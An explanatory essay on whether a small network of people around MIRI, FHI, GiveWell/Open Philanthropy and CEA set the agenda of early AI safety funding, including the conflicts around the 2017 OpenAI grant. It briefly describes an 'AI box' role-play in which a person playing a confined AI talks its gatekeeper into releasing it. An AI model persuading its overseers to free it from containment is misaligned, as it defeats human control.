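# How Much a Small Network of People Shaped AI Safety Funding

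## The organisations, the people and the claim at issue

AI safety is the field that tries to reduce the risk of severe harm from artificial intelligence. Its founders worried more about future machines that would outthink people at most tasks than about the software of their day. Alignment is the problem within the field of making an AI system pursue the goals its makers or users intend. Other AI safety work includes drafting rules for AI companies.

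AI safety philanthropy is private giving, as distinct from company or government spending, meant to reduce catastrophic harm from AI. The field was small in 2011, when the Singularity Institute, a non-profit that described itself as the only organisation dedicated to catastrophic risk from AI, ran on about $500,000 a year. By 2023 a single grantmaker, Open Philanthropy, had put some $330 million into the field, according to Campos and Schiff's *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, an academic chapter on these funders and the groups they pay for. The claim at issue is that a small circle of people, most of whom knew one another by the early 2010s, decided between them that AI deserved the money, what sort of work it should fund and who should get it.

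### The organisations around 2012

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, and the internet entrepreneurs Brian and Sabine Atkins founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000. It was called the Singularity Institute until January 2013. According to *Timeline of AI safety*, an online chronology of the field, its first official mission was to create a "Friendly, self-improving" AI, where "Friendly" meant that the AI's goals would be good for people. Michael Vassar, then its president, reasoned in the institute's *Strategic Plan* (2011) that once machines surpass people at designing AI, they could improve themselves very quickly, and the result would depend on whether their goals were stable and beneficial.

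The institute was small and short of money. The charity evaluator Holden Karnofsky interviewed its staff in February 2011, and his notes (Karnofsky 2011) list four full-time employees on salaries between $36,000 and $80,000, and a residential fellows' programme that cost about $15,000 a month. Income over the previous year was between $500,000 and $700,000, including $250,000 from the investor Peter Thiel. That December the institute's blog post *A brief summary of recent happenings at the Singularity Institute* (2011) put its bank balance at about $500,000 and its annual payroll at $350,000.

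Besides doing research, this handful of people ran the Singularity Summit, a conference with about 1,000 attendees, and taught courses in clear thinking. In the winter of 2012–13 Singularity University bought the Summit, the new Center for Applied Rationality took over the teaching, and MIRI (2013) announced its new name along with "a singular focus on research". A month later MIRI's *Welcome to Intelligence.org* (2013) described the change as a move away from "movement-building".

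The philosopher Nick Bostrom founded the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford in 2005 with money from James Martin. Sandberg (2024) recalls three salaried researchers besides Bostrom in the early years and around 40 staff at the peak, shortly before the pandemic. His *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024* is an insider's history, and he warns that it is neither unbiased nor complete. FHI's main funding around 2012 was £1.2 million for 2012 to 2014, plus £225,000 from a private donor, or a little under £500,000 a year in total. Its first major project, funded by the European Union, was on the ethics of human enhancement, and AI became a primary topic only from about 2011. FHI hired Stuart Armstrong and Daniel Dewey as technical AI safety researchers in 2011 and 2012.

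Karnofsky and his co-worker Elie Hassenfeld left their jobs in 2007, raised $300,000 from former colleagues and set up GiveWell to find out which charities help people most per dollar. GiveWell had nothing to do with AI. In *How to Do the Most Good* (Klein, 2021), an interview transcript, Karnofsky told the journalist Ezra Klein that they looked for programmes with strong evidence, low cost and room for more money. The Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out mosquito nets, was the first charity that seemed to them to meet all three criteria.

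Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna created the foundation Good Ventures in 2011 (Coefficient Giving's profile page, *Cari Tuna*). They meant to give away most of their wealth, and they met GiveWell's staff that same year (Karnofsky, 2012, *GiveWell and Good Ventures*). GiveWell (2013) counted $750,000 in grants from the foundation to charities GiveWell recommended in 2011. For 2012 it counted $2 million, plus $1.1 million to other groups where GiveWell had played a significant role in the grants. In its second year, the foundation was already giving away, with GiveWell's help, about six times what the Singularity Institute spent in a year.

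Open Philanthropy began inside GiveWell as GiveWell Labs and was not yet a separate body in 2012 (editor's note to Karnofsky 2012, *Some History Behind Our Shifting Approach to Research*). It became the Open Philanthropy Project in 2014, separated from GiveWell in June 2017 and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. Karnofsky told Klein that advising one very rich family, as opposed to the general public, opened up riskier options. He calls this approach "hits-based giving", in which many grants may fail so long as a few succeed enormously. This change of standard matters a good deal here because a grant for AI safety could hardly have met GiveWell's original standard of proof.

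The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) formed in Oxford in the same few years, around the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill. It was an umbrella body for groups that encouraged people to give more, and more effectively.

### Rationalists and effective altruists

Two communities supplied these organisations with staff, readers and small donors. One, the rationalist community, grew out of two blogs. Overcoming Bias started in November 2006 as a group blog connected with FHI, and later became the economist Robin Hanson's own blog. Yudkowsky's posts there led to LessWrong, a discussion site that the Singularity Institute counted among its main achievements. The site's core text was the Sequences, a long series of Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning. Campos and Schiff describe a culture that prizes calculation and open discussion of unwelcome conclusions. By August 2011 the site had over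 100,000 unique visitors a month, and the Singularity Institute called the community "a critical source of funding and talent".

Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good and then to fund or carry them out. Campos and Schiff credit a group of Oxford academics with coining the name in 2011, and describe the movement as a convergence of rationalism, altruism and concern for the far future. Sandberg instead traces it to moral philosophy and economics, and above all to Ord's finding that health programmes in poor countries differ in cost-effectiveness by many orders of magnitude. Sandberg's account fits GiveWell's beginnings better. Karnofsky told Klein that GiveWell started with two young men who wanted to know where to give their money, and his story doesn't involve superintelligence.

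Between 2009 and 2013 the communities mixed, in Oxford largely through people they had in common. Ord took part in FHI's seminars while he was building effective altruism. According to Sandberg, effective altruists took up existential risk, the danger that humanity dies out or permanently loses its potential, and FHI began choosing topics by how much difference its own work would make.

In America, the two groups approached each other. In June 2010 GiveWell (2010) told its readers that the Singularity Institute did not look like a strong opportunity for donors. The post's author, Karnofsky, added that he was open to changing his mind and would attend that year's Summit. Nick Beckstead commented on the post that he had "a lot of questions about existential risks"; four years later he co-wrote an FHI report on technological risk with Bostrom, Ord and MacAskill. The Singularity Institute's 2011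 plan lists "optimal philanthropy", an earlier label for much the same circle, among the communities the institute meant to court.

In May 2012 Karnofsky posted a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. According to *Holden Karnofsky*, a profile on the Alignment Forum, it became the most-upvoted article in LessWrong's history. The rationalists evidently welcomed criticism from the charity world, which is a sign that the two groups shared an audience, though not that they agreed. By February 2013 GiveWell had moved from New York to San Francisco, where it shared an office with Good Ventures, across the bay from MIRI.

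### Dates

Secondary histories disagree on several of these dates, and the errors matter because an event can only influence what comes after it. Campos and Schiff date FHI's founding to 2003, while Sandberg and the Oxford Martin School's *The Future of Humanity Institute* both give 2005. The Oxford centre for practical ethics that housed FHI in its early years did open in 2003, which may explain the error.

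Campos and Schiff also date Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* to 2013 in their text, though their citation gives the correct year, 2014. Bostrom started the project in 2009, and FHI gave an early manuscript to attendees of its January 2011 conference, where Demis Hassabis of the newly founded DeepMind spoke. Someone inside the network could therefore have read Bostrom's case more than three years before the book was published.

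MIRI's starting date depends on what counts as its start. The organisation was founded in 2000 and took the name MIRI in 2013. Campos and Schiff place its turn towards AI risk in 2005, and *Timeline of AI safety* dates the change in its official mission to 2007. But Yudkowsky published *Creating Friendly AI* in 2001, so the concern with a machine's goals predates both changes.

| Date | Event | Source |
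|---|---|---|
| July 2000 | Yudkowsky and the Atkinses found the Singularity Institute | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2005 | Bostrom founds FHI | Sandberg |
| November 2006 | Overcoming Bias opens | Sandberg |
| 2007 | Karnofsky and Hassenfeld start GiveWell | GiveWell |
| February 2011 | Karnofsky interviews the Singularity Institute's staff | Karnofsky |
| 2011 | Tuna and Moskovitz create Good Ventures | Coefficient Giving |
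| May 2012 | Karnofsky posts his critique on LessWrong | *Holden Karnofsky* |
| January 2013 | The Singularity Institute becomes MIRI | MIRI |
| 2014 | Bostrom publishes *Superintelligence* | Sandberg |
| 2015 | The AI laboratory OpenAI opens, with backing from Elon Musk and Sam Altman | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| 2016 | Open Philanthropy makes AI safety a focus area | *Timeline of AI safety* |
| June 2017 | Open Philanthropy separates from GiveWell | GiveWell |

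### The claim, and three things "agenda" can mean

The claim at issue is that a few dozen people, moving among these organisations, largely set the agenda of early AI safety philanthropy, from roughly 2007 to 2017. The most important to this claim are the bridging people, who held roles in two or more of the organisations, or regularly advised them, and so carried ideas and trust between them. The rival explanations are that the arguments persuaded funders on their merits, that progress in AI made the subject impossible to ignore, or that one couple's fortune determined the agenda.

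The Singularity Institute had four full-time employees in early 2011, and FHI was little bigger in its first years, so a few dozen people were nearly everyone who worked on AI risk. This makes the claim easy to believe but hard to prove. Any donor who took an interest in the subject would have ended up talking to some of them, and the personal connections would look much the same whether they had attracted the money or just happened to work in the field that received it.

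"Agenda" also conflates three choices. The first is the cause, meaning whether to fund work on AI risk at all. The second is the kind of work. One option is agent foundations, which is mathematical and philosophical research on idealised reasoning agents. One of its questions, already on the Singularity Institute's list in 2011, is how a machine could keep rewriting its own code and still hold on to the same goal. Other options are machine-learning alignment, which studies the learning systems that engineers are building, and policy research. The third choice is the grantees, the people and organisations that receive the money.

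A person may succeed on one of these and fail on another. In the February 2011 interview, Karnofsky accepted much of the Singularity Institute's case for the cause. He agreed that unfriendly AI threatened humanity's existence and that a friendly AI, if it came first, would do enormous good. He still would not recommend the institute, because he doubted that it had the right team or approach. By 2017 AI safety was an official focus of Open Philanthropy, which made grants that year of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI. Yudkowsky's side had got what it wanted on the cause, but the largest grant went to a laboratory that was building AI.

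### What would prove influence

Anyone who says that a person or group influenced a funder has to establish three things. One is that the parties had contact, meaning they met, corresponded, worked together or at least read one another's work. Dated notes, job histories and shared authorship can show this, and for this network they often do.

Transmission is harder to show, because the funder must have got the view from the other party. Good evidence would be a position that the funder took up only after the contact, ideally for the same reasons as the other party. A shared conclusion alone is weak evidence, because two people can reach it from the same book.

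The hardest claim to establish is that the funder would have chosen differently without the contact. Effective altruists apply this counterfactual reasoning to their own grants. Campos and Schiff give the example of a researcher whose line of work ten other teams are also pursuing. Her effect may be small, since the others might have found her results anyway. They also report a dispute over the $30 million for OpenAI, in which defenders of the grant argued that OpenAI would otherwise have raised the money elsewhere, or a little sooner. Similarly, if someone else would have given a donor the same advice a year later, the adviser changed little more than the timing.

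The Singularity Institute's dealings with GiveWell show how the test works. There was clearly contact, but transmission is doubtful. Karnofsky already agreed with many of the institute's more controversial premises before the interview, and he left unconvinced of its staff's competence, the point on which they most needed to persuade him. He also rejected the argument that the stakes were so vast that even a minute chance of success would justify a donation, and the staff said they agreed with him on this. GiveWell did not recommend the institute, and presumably would not have done so if the two sides had never met.

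That verdict holds for 2011, but conversations can take years to have an effect, and Open Philanthropy did eventually fund MIRI. Over a longer gap, though, more other causes could have contributed. *Superintelligence* was published, Musk became a donor and OpenAI was founded between that interview and Open Philanthropy's 2016 decision to make AI a focus area. Any of these might have persuaded a funder who had never spoken to the Singularity Institute.

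## The case that a few dozen connecting people set the agenda

According to the network view, funders' choices about AI followed largely from whom the connecting people knew and trusted. The view doesn't depend on any one conversation, and GiveWell's 2011 interview with the Singularity Institute did little by itself to change anyone's mind. Sociologists have studied such connecting people since the 1970s, and their theory helps explain how a handful of researchers with very little money could steer a much richer donor.

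### Weak ties and structural holes

In *The Strength of Weak Ties*, Granovetter (1973) concluded that news and influence travel between groups mostly through weak personal ties. He judges a tie's strength by the time two people spend together, its emotional intensity, how much they confide in each other and the favours they exchange. The stronger the tie, the more their circles of friends overlap, partly because people who spend a lot of time with the same friend tend to meet. If Ann spends 60% of her time with Ben and, independently, 40% with Clare, all three will be together 24% of the time, and Ben and Clare will soon get to know each other. It should therefore be rare for someone to have two close friends who don't know each other, a pattern Granovetter calls the forbidden triad. He cites a study of 651 friendship charts, in 90% of which the pattern appeared less often than chance would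 predict.

Granovetter defines a bridge as a tie that provides the only path between two people, so anything passing from one person's circle to the other's has to cross it. Close friends can hardly ever form a bridge. If Ann is close to both Ben and Clare, then Ben and Clare know each other, and news can get from Ann to Ben through Clare. Bridges are therefore weak ties. Large networks nearly always contain some roundabout route, so Granovetter also counts local bridges, which are ties whose removal would force a long detour. A local bridge matters more when the detour is longer.

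This matters most for ideas that sound strange. Earlier studies had found that respected, central people lead in adopting safe novelties but leave risky ones to people on the margins, probably because central people have reputations to protect. Granovetter pointed out that truly marginal people could hardly spread an idea widely. A strange idea has to win over more people than a safe one before it spreads unaided, and people with many casual acquaintances in different circles are best placed to take it that far. He was inferring this, since almost nobody had traced an innovation from person to person.

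AI risk was a strange idea in 2007, the year GiveWell started. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind* (2016), Karnofsky gives an unusual first-hand account of how the idea reached him. He began in 2007 to meet people such as Michael Vassar and Carl Shulman, a young researcher in Yudkowsky's circle. They told him about Yudkowsky's views and about Bostrom's argument that reducing existential risk was the most promising way to do good. When Karnofsky tried this sort of reasoning on his friends, they generally thought the arguments "seem crazy in a way that's hard to refute explicitly". Someone whose friends react like that will probably hear the case put well only by people outside his usual circle.

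In *Structural Holes and Good Ideas*, Burt (2004) looks at what people gain from being well placed in a network. People within a group tend to think alike, and Burt calls the gaps between groups structural holes. He compares two imaginary people with seven contacts each. James's contacts all know one another, so he can get them to work together but hears little that is new. Robert's contacts come from three separate groups and don't know each other, so he learns early what each group thinks and can restate it in terms the others will accept.

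Burt tested the idea on several hundred supply-chain managers at a large American electronics company. He asked each of them for their best idea for improving operations, and two senior managers judged the answers. Both judges dismissed about a third of the ideas. Managers whose contacts spanned gaps between groups were more likely to offer an idea and to discuss it with colleagues, and the judges were less likely to dismiss their ideas. Age and education made no difference. Burt describes this creativity as "an import-export business", because an idea that is commonplace in one group can be a discovery in another.

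He says a broker, his word for a person like Robert, can tell each group about the other's concerns, transfer a practice, spot an analogy, or combine both groups' ideas into something new. All four happened around AI safety. Shulman and Vassar told a charity evaluator about the Singularity Institute's concerns, and Toby Ord helped bring the effective altruists' habit of comparing causes into FHI. Luke Muehlhauser, who had run MIRI, later searched the history of other young fields for lessons about this one. The idea that a donor could weigh human extinction against malaria on a single scale combines FHI's subject with GiveWell's question.

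Burt's results give less support to the idea that brokers change the organisations around them. His managers mostly took their ideas to people they already knew well. Of the colleagues they named, 36% were the manager's most central contact, 25% the second most central and 13% the third. The company paid brokers more and promoted them faster, yet many gaps remained between its groups. Burt also warns that networks "do not act" and are only a context for action. A person may hold posts at two organisations without passing anything between them. In *Network Brokerage*, a review of this research, Kwon et al. (2020) note that brokers may pursue private goals or those of the group, which is why conflicts of interest come up in discussions of this network.

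### Nine careers

Prosopography, the study of a group through its members' careers and ties, is a way to find out who held which posts. The historian Lawrence Stone set out the procedure in 1971, and the *Prosopography* page of Harvard's China Biographical Database quotes his definition at length. The historian chooses a population, asks the same questions about every member, and compares the answers to find patterns. Stone's questions included birth, family, wealth, religion and experience of office. For AI safety philanthropy, the useful questions are where and when each person worked, in what role, and what they brought from one place to the next.

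*A short manual to the art of prosopography* (Verboven, Carlier and Dumolyn, 2007) distinguishes the study of small, well-documented elites, which requires close attention to individual cases, from the study of large, mostly anonymous populations, which suits statistics. It also advises asking only about things an outsider could verify, such as donations to a convent rather than belief in miracles. By that standard, a questionnaire about the AI safety network should cover a post at FHI in 2012 but not "influence". What a person carried falls in between, because establishing it takes both a document and some judgement.

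Shulman has one of the longest records. In August 2005, according to *Timeline of AI safety*, he was the gatekeeper in one of Yudkowsky's "AI box" experiments, a role-play in which Yudkowsky, as a confined AI, tried to talk a human gatekeeper into releasing it. Shulman let the AI out. He later became a research fellow at the Singularity Institute and then a research associate at FHI. He first brought Karnofsky an argument, and over the next nine years he gave him a reason to trust some of the people who made it. In his Open Philanthropy statement, Karnofsky singles out Shulman's reasoning for praise and compares Shulman's critical way of reading to GiveWell's own.

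Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey both moved from FHI to Open Philanthropy. Beckstead also shared a house with Karnofsky, who writes that Beckstead was one source of his growing exposure to effective altruists' views. At Open Philanthropy, Beckstead led the work on grants to help the effective altruist community grow, so the same person who had helped bring the community's views to the funder also helped direct money to the community. In 2015 Open Philanthropy contracted Dewey to survey the whole field. Such a survey strongly affects who gets grants, because a funder is unlikely to support researchers it has never heard of.

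Muehlhauser was executive director of MIRI from 2011 to 2015, so he knew its strengths and failings from the inside when he went to work on Open Philanthropy. Ord linked FHI, where he was a researcher, to CEA, which he helped start. Paul Christiano, a computer scientist then at Berkeley, wrote a paper with Yudkowsky in 2013 and was advising Open Philanthropy on technical questions by 2016. He favored alignment research that works with machine learning.

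Jason Matheny, Helen Toner and Jaan Tallinn connected the circle to organisations outside it. Matheny worked on existential risk at FHI before going into the US government, where he became director of the intelligence research agency IARPA in 2015. He then founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) in Washington, which opened in 2019 with $55 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Toner, who had been a research analyst at Open Philanthropy, joined him there, and together they took AI safety into Washington policy work. Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, provided money, and *Timeline of AI safety* names him and Thiel as the key funders from 2000 to 2012. He also helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from technology.

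### The count depends on the rule

A strict rule would count people as connecting only if, by the end of 2016, they had held formal posts at two or more of MIRI, FHI, CEA, and GiveWell/Open Philanthropy (counted as one). A looser rule would also include advisers, donors and board members.

| Person | Ties to the four bodies by the end of 2016 | Strict rule | Loose rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nick Beckstead | FHI researcher; Open Philanthropy staff | Yes | Yes |
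| Daniel Dewey | FHI researcher; Open Philanthropy contractor, then staff | Yes | Yes |
| Luke Muehlhauser | MIRI director; Open Philanthropy staff | Yes | Yes |
| Toby Ord | FHI researcher; CEA co-founder | Yes | Yes |
| Carl Shulman | Singularity Institute research fellow; FHI research associate | If an associateship counts | Yes |
| Paul Christiano | Open Philanthropy adviser; co-author with Yudkowsky | No | If co-authorship counts as advice |
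| Jaan Tallinn | Donor to the Singularity Institute | No | No |
| Jason Matheny | FHI researcher | No | No |
| Helen Toner | Open Philanthropy staff | No | No |

Karnofsky's and Sandberg's accounts document the moves of Beckstead, Dewey and Ord. The other positions come from general knowledge of these people's careers, so exact months are worth checking against staff pages.

Four people meet the strict rule, or five if an associateship is formal enough. Five or six meet the loose rule. Adding the Cambridge centre and the Future of Life Institute to the list of bodies would bring in Tallinn, for a total of seven. Also moving the cut-off to 2019 and adding CSET would bring in Matheny and Toner, so all nine would qualify.

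Neither rule works well. The strict one excludes Yudkowsky, Bostrom and Karnofsky because each kept his main post at one organisation throughout. They are closer to Burt's James than to his Robert, but any history of the subject would include them. The loose rule admits donors, so Moskovitz and Tuna would qualify once their foundation gave money to a second organisation on the list. If the couple count as members of the network, we can no longer distinguish the view that the network set the agenda from the rival view that their fortune did.

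"A few dozen" also seems too many, since most people who worked on AI risk around 2011 stayed where they were. About half a dozen of the best-known people are known to have moved between these organizations, though a thorough search would add less famous ones.

The dates of the connections are more informative than their total number. Verboven and colleagues give the example of officials who had successful careers and upper-class wives, where only the chronology can show whether the marriage helped the career or the career led to the marriage. Open Philanthropy began looking into AI risk in January 2014, and by early 2015 Karnofsky accepted that the alignment problem was real. Dewey's contract and Muehlhauser's move both date from 2015, so neither can explain why he changed his mind. Shulman's contact with him began early enough, but Karnofsky remained a sceptic for at least five years afterwards.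 The roster therefore gives only modest support to the claim that this circle got AI risk onto the list of causes. It gives much stronger support to the claim that the circle influenced which kinds of work and which grantees were funded. When Open Philanthropy made its first large AI grants in 2016 and 2017, three of the four people who clearly pass the strict rule were already working for it.

In the Open Philanthropy statement, Karnofsky explains that the organisation deliberately gave key individuals, himself included, major weight in choosing causes and grants. One person's acquaintances would matter less in a foundation where committees make the decisions. This reliance on individuals is probably the best argument for the network view, since it explains how a few friendships could move a great deal of money when very few people had to be convinced, rather than a whole profession.

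Granovetter's theory also suggests that Karnofsky's early, weak ties mattered more than his later, closer ones. Sharing a house is a strong tie, and strong ties rarely link separate groups. By the time Karnofsky and Beckstead were housemates, Karnofsky already worked with many GiveWell and Open Philanthropy employees who considered themselves effective altruists. He would have heard most of the same views without Beckstead, perhaps a little later. In 2007 he had far fewer ways to hear those views, so his slight acquaintance with Shulman and Vassar probably made more difference.

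### A larger dataset

The web developer Issa Rice has compiled data that would allow a much bigger count. His site AI Watch, which he began building in October 2017, tracks people and organisations in AI safety. A typical record gives a person, an organisation, a job title, start and end dates, and web addresses as evidence. A sister site, Org Watch, has covered positions outside AI safety since June 2018, which matters here because most jobs at GiveWell and CEA had nothing to do with AI. Rice keeps the data for both sites in the public AI Watch repository. To repeat the count, one would take every record for the four bodies, merge the Singularity Institute with MIRI and GiveWell with Open Philanthropy, drop posts that began after December 2016, and list everyone who still has posts at two or more.

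The result would be more systematic than a list of nine famous names, but it would share some of the same weaknesses. Rice calls his way of finding people for AI Watch "an informal process" and says the people still missing are mostly individual researchers. He also describes a listing as mostly a "sociological indication" that someone is associated with these communities. Listings are therefore suitable for counting ties, but they don't show whether anyone used those ties to persuade a funder. Rice started in late 2017, so he had to reconstruct the earlier years, presumably from old web pages, which tend to record people with job titles.

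Researchers outside the AI safety circle have had a similar suspicion about the present-day field. Bernholz and Blake built the *AI Civil Society Database*, a Stanford project, to test their hypothesis that a small, closely connected group of people is behind hundreds of new organisations for "trustworthy" or "safe" AI. They also suspected that these organisations include an unusual number of hybrids, which take many forms and names but have overlapping founders, funders or employees. These hypotheses are not evidence about 2007 to 2017, but they suggest that a count of this kind is worth doing across the whole field.

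### Who is missing, and what a tie proves

Every roster of this kind leaves out people who are missing from the sources, a group Verboven and colleagues call the dark number. In their example, a study of junior officers in the late Roman Republic, perhaps 1 to 2% of the officers appear in the sources, and relatives of important senators are over-represented, so nobody knows whether the findings hold for the rest. In AI safety, the dark number probably includes some of the Singularity Institute's residential fellows, who argued with potential donors, got nowhere and went on to other careers. Historians remember Shulman and Beckstead partly because the funder they talked to eventually agreed with them. If dozens of others had just as many contacts and changed nothing, the contacts explain less than they seem to.

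The selection can also be circular. Verboven and colleagues warn that if a historian picks an elite by looking for people who held political office, office-holding will appear typical of the elite. This roster has the same problem. Its nine people are the names that come up whenever someone discusses links between these organisations, so it is unsurprising that most of them have links. A fairer test would start with everybody who worked at any of the four bodies before 2017, then measure what fraction moved between them and whether the movers had more say over grants than those who stayed. Verboven and colleagues also caution that percentages mean little in a population of a few dozen.

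A tie between people doesn't prove that ideas passed between them either, as Verboven and colleagues note about political convictions. Between 2013 and 2015 Open Philanthropy chose its focus areas by importance, neglectedness and tractability. Karnofsky reports that most of the causes that excited effective altruists, including farm animal welfare and pandemic preparedness, did well by those criteria. The overlap could reflect the community's influence, as the network view holds, but two groups that both want to do as much good as possible, and use similar criteria, would probably arrive at similar lists without ever meeting.

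Karnofsky considered the question himself and called his changing social circle a factor, though "a relatively minor one". He is the best witness available, but people are not very good at judging how much their friends influence them, and he had reasons to prefer the answer he gave. His admission that it was a factor probably deserves more weight than his estimate of its size.

### Other fields that began small

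New fields often start with a few people who know each other, so this circle's small size may have little to do with AI. Muehlhauser's *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, published by Open Philanthropy in April 2017, looks at how several young fields developed and what donors contributed. He examined bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others more quickly.

Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics. Then heart transplants, and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment, raised questions that most doctors didn't want to spend time on. Theologians, philosophers and other scholars took up these questions full-time. The Rockefeller Foundation gave substantial initial funding to the first major institute, the Hastings Center, and the Kennedy Foundation funded the second, the Kennedy Institute of Ethics, in 1971. Within three years the Kennedy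 Institute had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students. Its early hires wrote the Belmont Report and *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, two of the most influential documents in the field. Muehlhauser estimates that donors spent between $10 million and $20 million from the late 1960s through the 1970s. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% did.

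Early bioethics closely parallels AI safety, with two institutes, a few foundations and a subject that the established profession had neglected. Muehlhauser relies on a 2013 history by Robert Baker, who argues that American organised medicine had left a vacuum of moral authority by refusing to make binding statements on ethics. Outsiders became the experts because nobody else wanted the role. In Europe, where medical societies had kept control, bioethicists had much less influence. Karnofsky found a similar vacuum in AI, concluding that no academic field had the relevant expertise and that nobody had clearly thought harder about the risks than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI.

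If Baker is right, the vacuum largely explains why bioethics arose, and another small group could have filled it. That is a reason not to give the members of any network too much credit for a field's existence. But it mattered a good deal which group got there first. The early bioethicists tended to be more theological and more cautious about new treatments than doctors were, and the laws and court decisions they influenced still have an outsized effect. Similarly, donors might eventually have noticed AI risk without the first people who took it up, but those people may still have had a lasting effect on which questions the field studied.

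Muehlhauser's other cases show that a small, committed circle does not guarantee growth. Cryonics, the freezing of the dead in the hope of reviving them, and molecular nanotechnology both had devoted advocates but grew very slowly. He suggests that these advocates courted the public before doing much technical work, and disparaged and antagonised scientists in neighbouring fields. The Singularity Institute of 2011, with its popular Summit and thin research record, ran a similar risk. Environmentalism and animal advocacy grew mainly through large networks of small funders, while small groups of large funders backed the conservative legal movement. Depending on a few rich people, as AI safety did, was therefore one of several possible ways to start.

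The comparison has its own weaknesses. Muehlhauser chose his cases partly because they resembled AI risk research as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016, so they can't show how common small beginnings are among new fields. He had also been director of MIRI and was writing for one of its funders. He cautions that his impressions of the cases he studied more quickly are more likely to be mistaken. He read most about bioethics, and his sense was that the field would have grown much more slowly without its early donors, though he adds that it is hard to be sure.

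## The case that the network was closed and favoured its own

Friends who bring a funder new ideas may also make it less critical of the people behind those ideas. The network view treats such connections as useful, but critics of AI safety philanthropy see a closed circle that paid its own members. They make four charges: that grantmakers had personal conflicts of interest, that a shared ideology screened out other concerns, that the people choosing the grants had learned to do so only inside the movement, and that the money bought undue influence over public policy.

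A funder could be guilty of any one of these without being guilty of the others. Critics have plenty of evidence that the people involved were close, but much less evidence that those ties changed a funding decision. To prove that, they would need to find a grant that an impartial funder with the same aims would have refused, or a rejected applicant whom such a funder would have accepted.

### Thirty million dollars and a board seat

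The best-documented conflict of interest concerns Open Philanthropy's grant of $30 million to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. According to Open Philanthropy's public write-up, *OpenAI General Support* (2017), Karnofsky would join OpenAI's board and, with one other member, oversee its safety and governance work. Open Philanthropy thought the money would probably do some good by itself, but the case for the grant depended on this partnership. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and press for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and good basic research.

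Open Philanthropy wanted to be close to an organisation that was trying to build transformative AI (AI that would change the world on the scale of the industrial revolution), was advancing the state of the art and employed top researchers. It thought that OpenAI and DeepMind fitted best, and that a third company, Vicarious, published too little for anyone to judge. It also thought that if transformative AI came within 20 years, OpenAI would probably have far more influence over events than any group that worked only on reducing risk.

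The write-up ends with the disclosure that Dario Amodei and Paul Christiano, both researchers at OpenAI, were technical advisers to Open Philanthropy and lived in the same house as Karnofsky, who was engaged to Amodei's sister Daniela. Karnofsky, the head of the funder, was therefore joining the board of an organisation that employed two of his housemates, one of them his future brother-in-law.

Earlier in the write-up, Open Philanthropy said it based its view that OpenAI and DeepMind were the leading candidates "in large part on the views of our technical advisors", two of whom, Amodei and Christiano, worked at OpenAI. It did not say which advisers it had relied on, or whether those two had stood aside. It also gave the informal relationships between its staff and OpenAI's as a reason to expect good communication. By the funder's own account, closeness counted in the grant's favour, though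 we can't tell from this whether the grant would have failed without it.

The list also left out a tie on the donor's side. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (2023) reported that Sam Altman, later OpenAI's chief executive, had led a $50 million investment in 2016 in Asana, the software company that Moskovitz founded and ran. A year later, Moskovitz's money funded a grant to OpenAI. Mike Levine, a spokesman for Open Philanthropy, told Politico that the grant was for AI safety work and was "not an equity investment". OpenAI was a non-profit at the time, which makes a direct exchange of favours less likely, but readers of the disclosure would still have wanted to know about the Asana investment.

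The blogger Benjamin Ross Hoffman suspected a different kind of bargain, in which Open Philanthropy's support made OpenAI look like a safety project and Open Philanthropy gained standing with a leading laboratory. In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive* (Hoffman 2017), he reasoned that if the money was too small to matter much to OpenAI, then OpenAI must have been getting something else, which he thought was validation. By his count, the grant was larger than all of Open Philanthropy's other AI safety grants combined.

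The usual defence is that Open Philanthropy disclosed its conflicts. It volunteered personal facts that most outsiders would never have discovered, and it has published a summary of its conflict-of-interest policy, with sections on disclosing and resolving conflicts. Disclosure gives readers a reason to discount the funder's judgement, but no way to work out by how much. In this case the explanation wasn't independent of the grantee either, since OpenAI's staff reviewed the text before publication.

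A better defence is that there were hardly any alternatives. DeepMind belonged to Google, so a charity could not have got a board seat there with a grant. A disinterested funder who accepted Open Philanthropy's premises would probably have funded OpenAI too. Open Philanthropy also disagreed with OpenAI's emphasis, at its launch, on distributing AI widely. It thought this might prove dangerous, for example if some breakthroughs had to stay secret to prevent misuse.

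The ties could more easily have affected the size and form of the grant. OpenAI had originally approached Open Philanthropy about money for safety research, and Open Philanthropy responded with the larger proposal. A funder with no friends at OpenAI might have funded only the safety research, and might have been slower to conclude that OpenAI's leaders were "highly value-aligned" with it.

Defenders of the grant also say that OpenAI would have found the money anyway, since its founding backers had pledged up to $1 billion and it turned to outside investors in 2019. Sceptics reply that progress in AI research is unpredictable, so more money buys more experiments and more chances of a breakthrough. They also doubt that OpenAI would have given up a board seat for money it could easily get elsewhere. Defenders answer that young organisations routinely offer seats to their main backers.

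If the defenders are right, the grant did little to speed up AI, but that doesn't show whether favouritism played a part. It also makes Hoffman's question harder to avoid, since a funder needs a good reason to give $30 million to an organisation that could do without it, and the board seat is the only possible one. Open Philanthropy promised to ask whether the partnership had led to concrete differences in OpenAI's activities, but outsiders can seldom learn what a director achieved in private, so the value of the seat is almost impossible to check.

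Karnofsky's family tie later extended to a second AI company. In 2021 Dario Amodei became chief executive of Anthropic, a new company founded by former OpenAI staff, and Daniela Amodei, by then married to Karnofsky, became its president. Politico reported in 2023 that Moskovitz had been an early investor and that Luke Muehlhauser, who ran Open Philanthropy's AI policy grants, sat on the company's board. Moskovitz promised to put any returns back into philanthropy, and Levine said that Muehlhauser had no financial interest in the company. None of this can have influenced the 2017 grant, but it shows that the ties disclosed then were more than a passing coincidence.

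### A shared ideology

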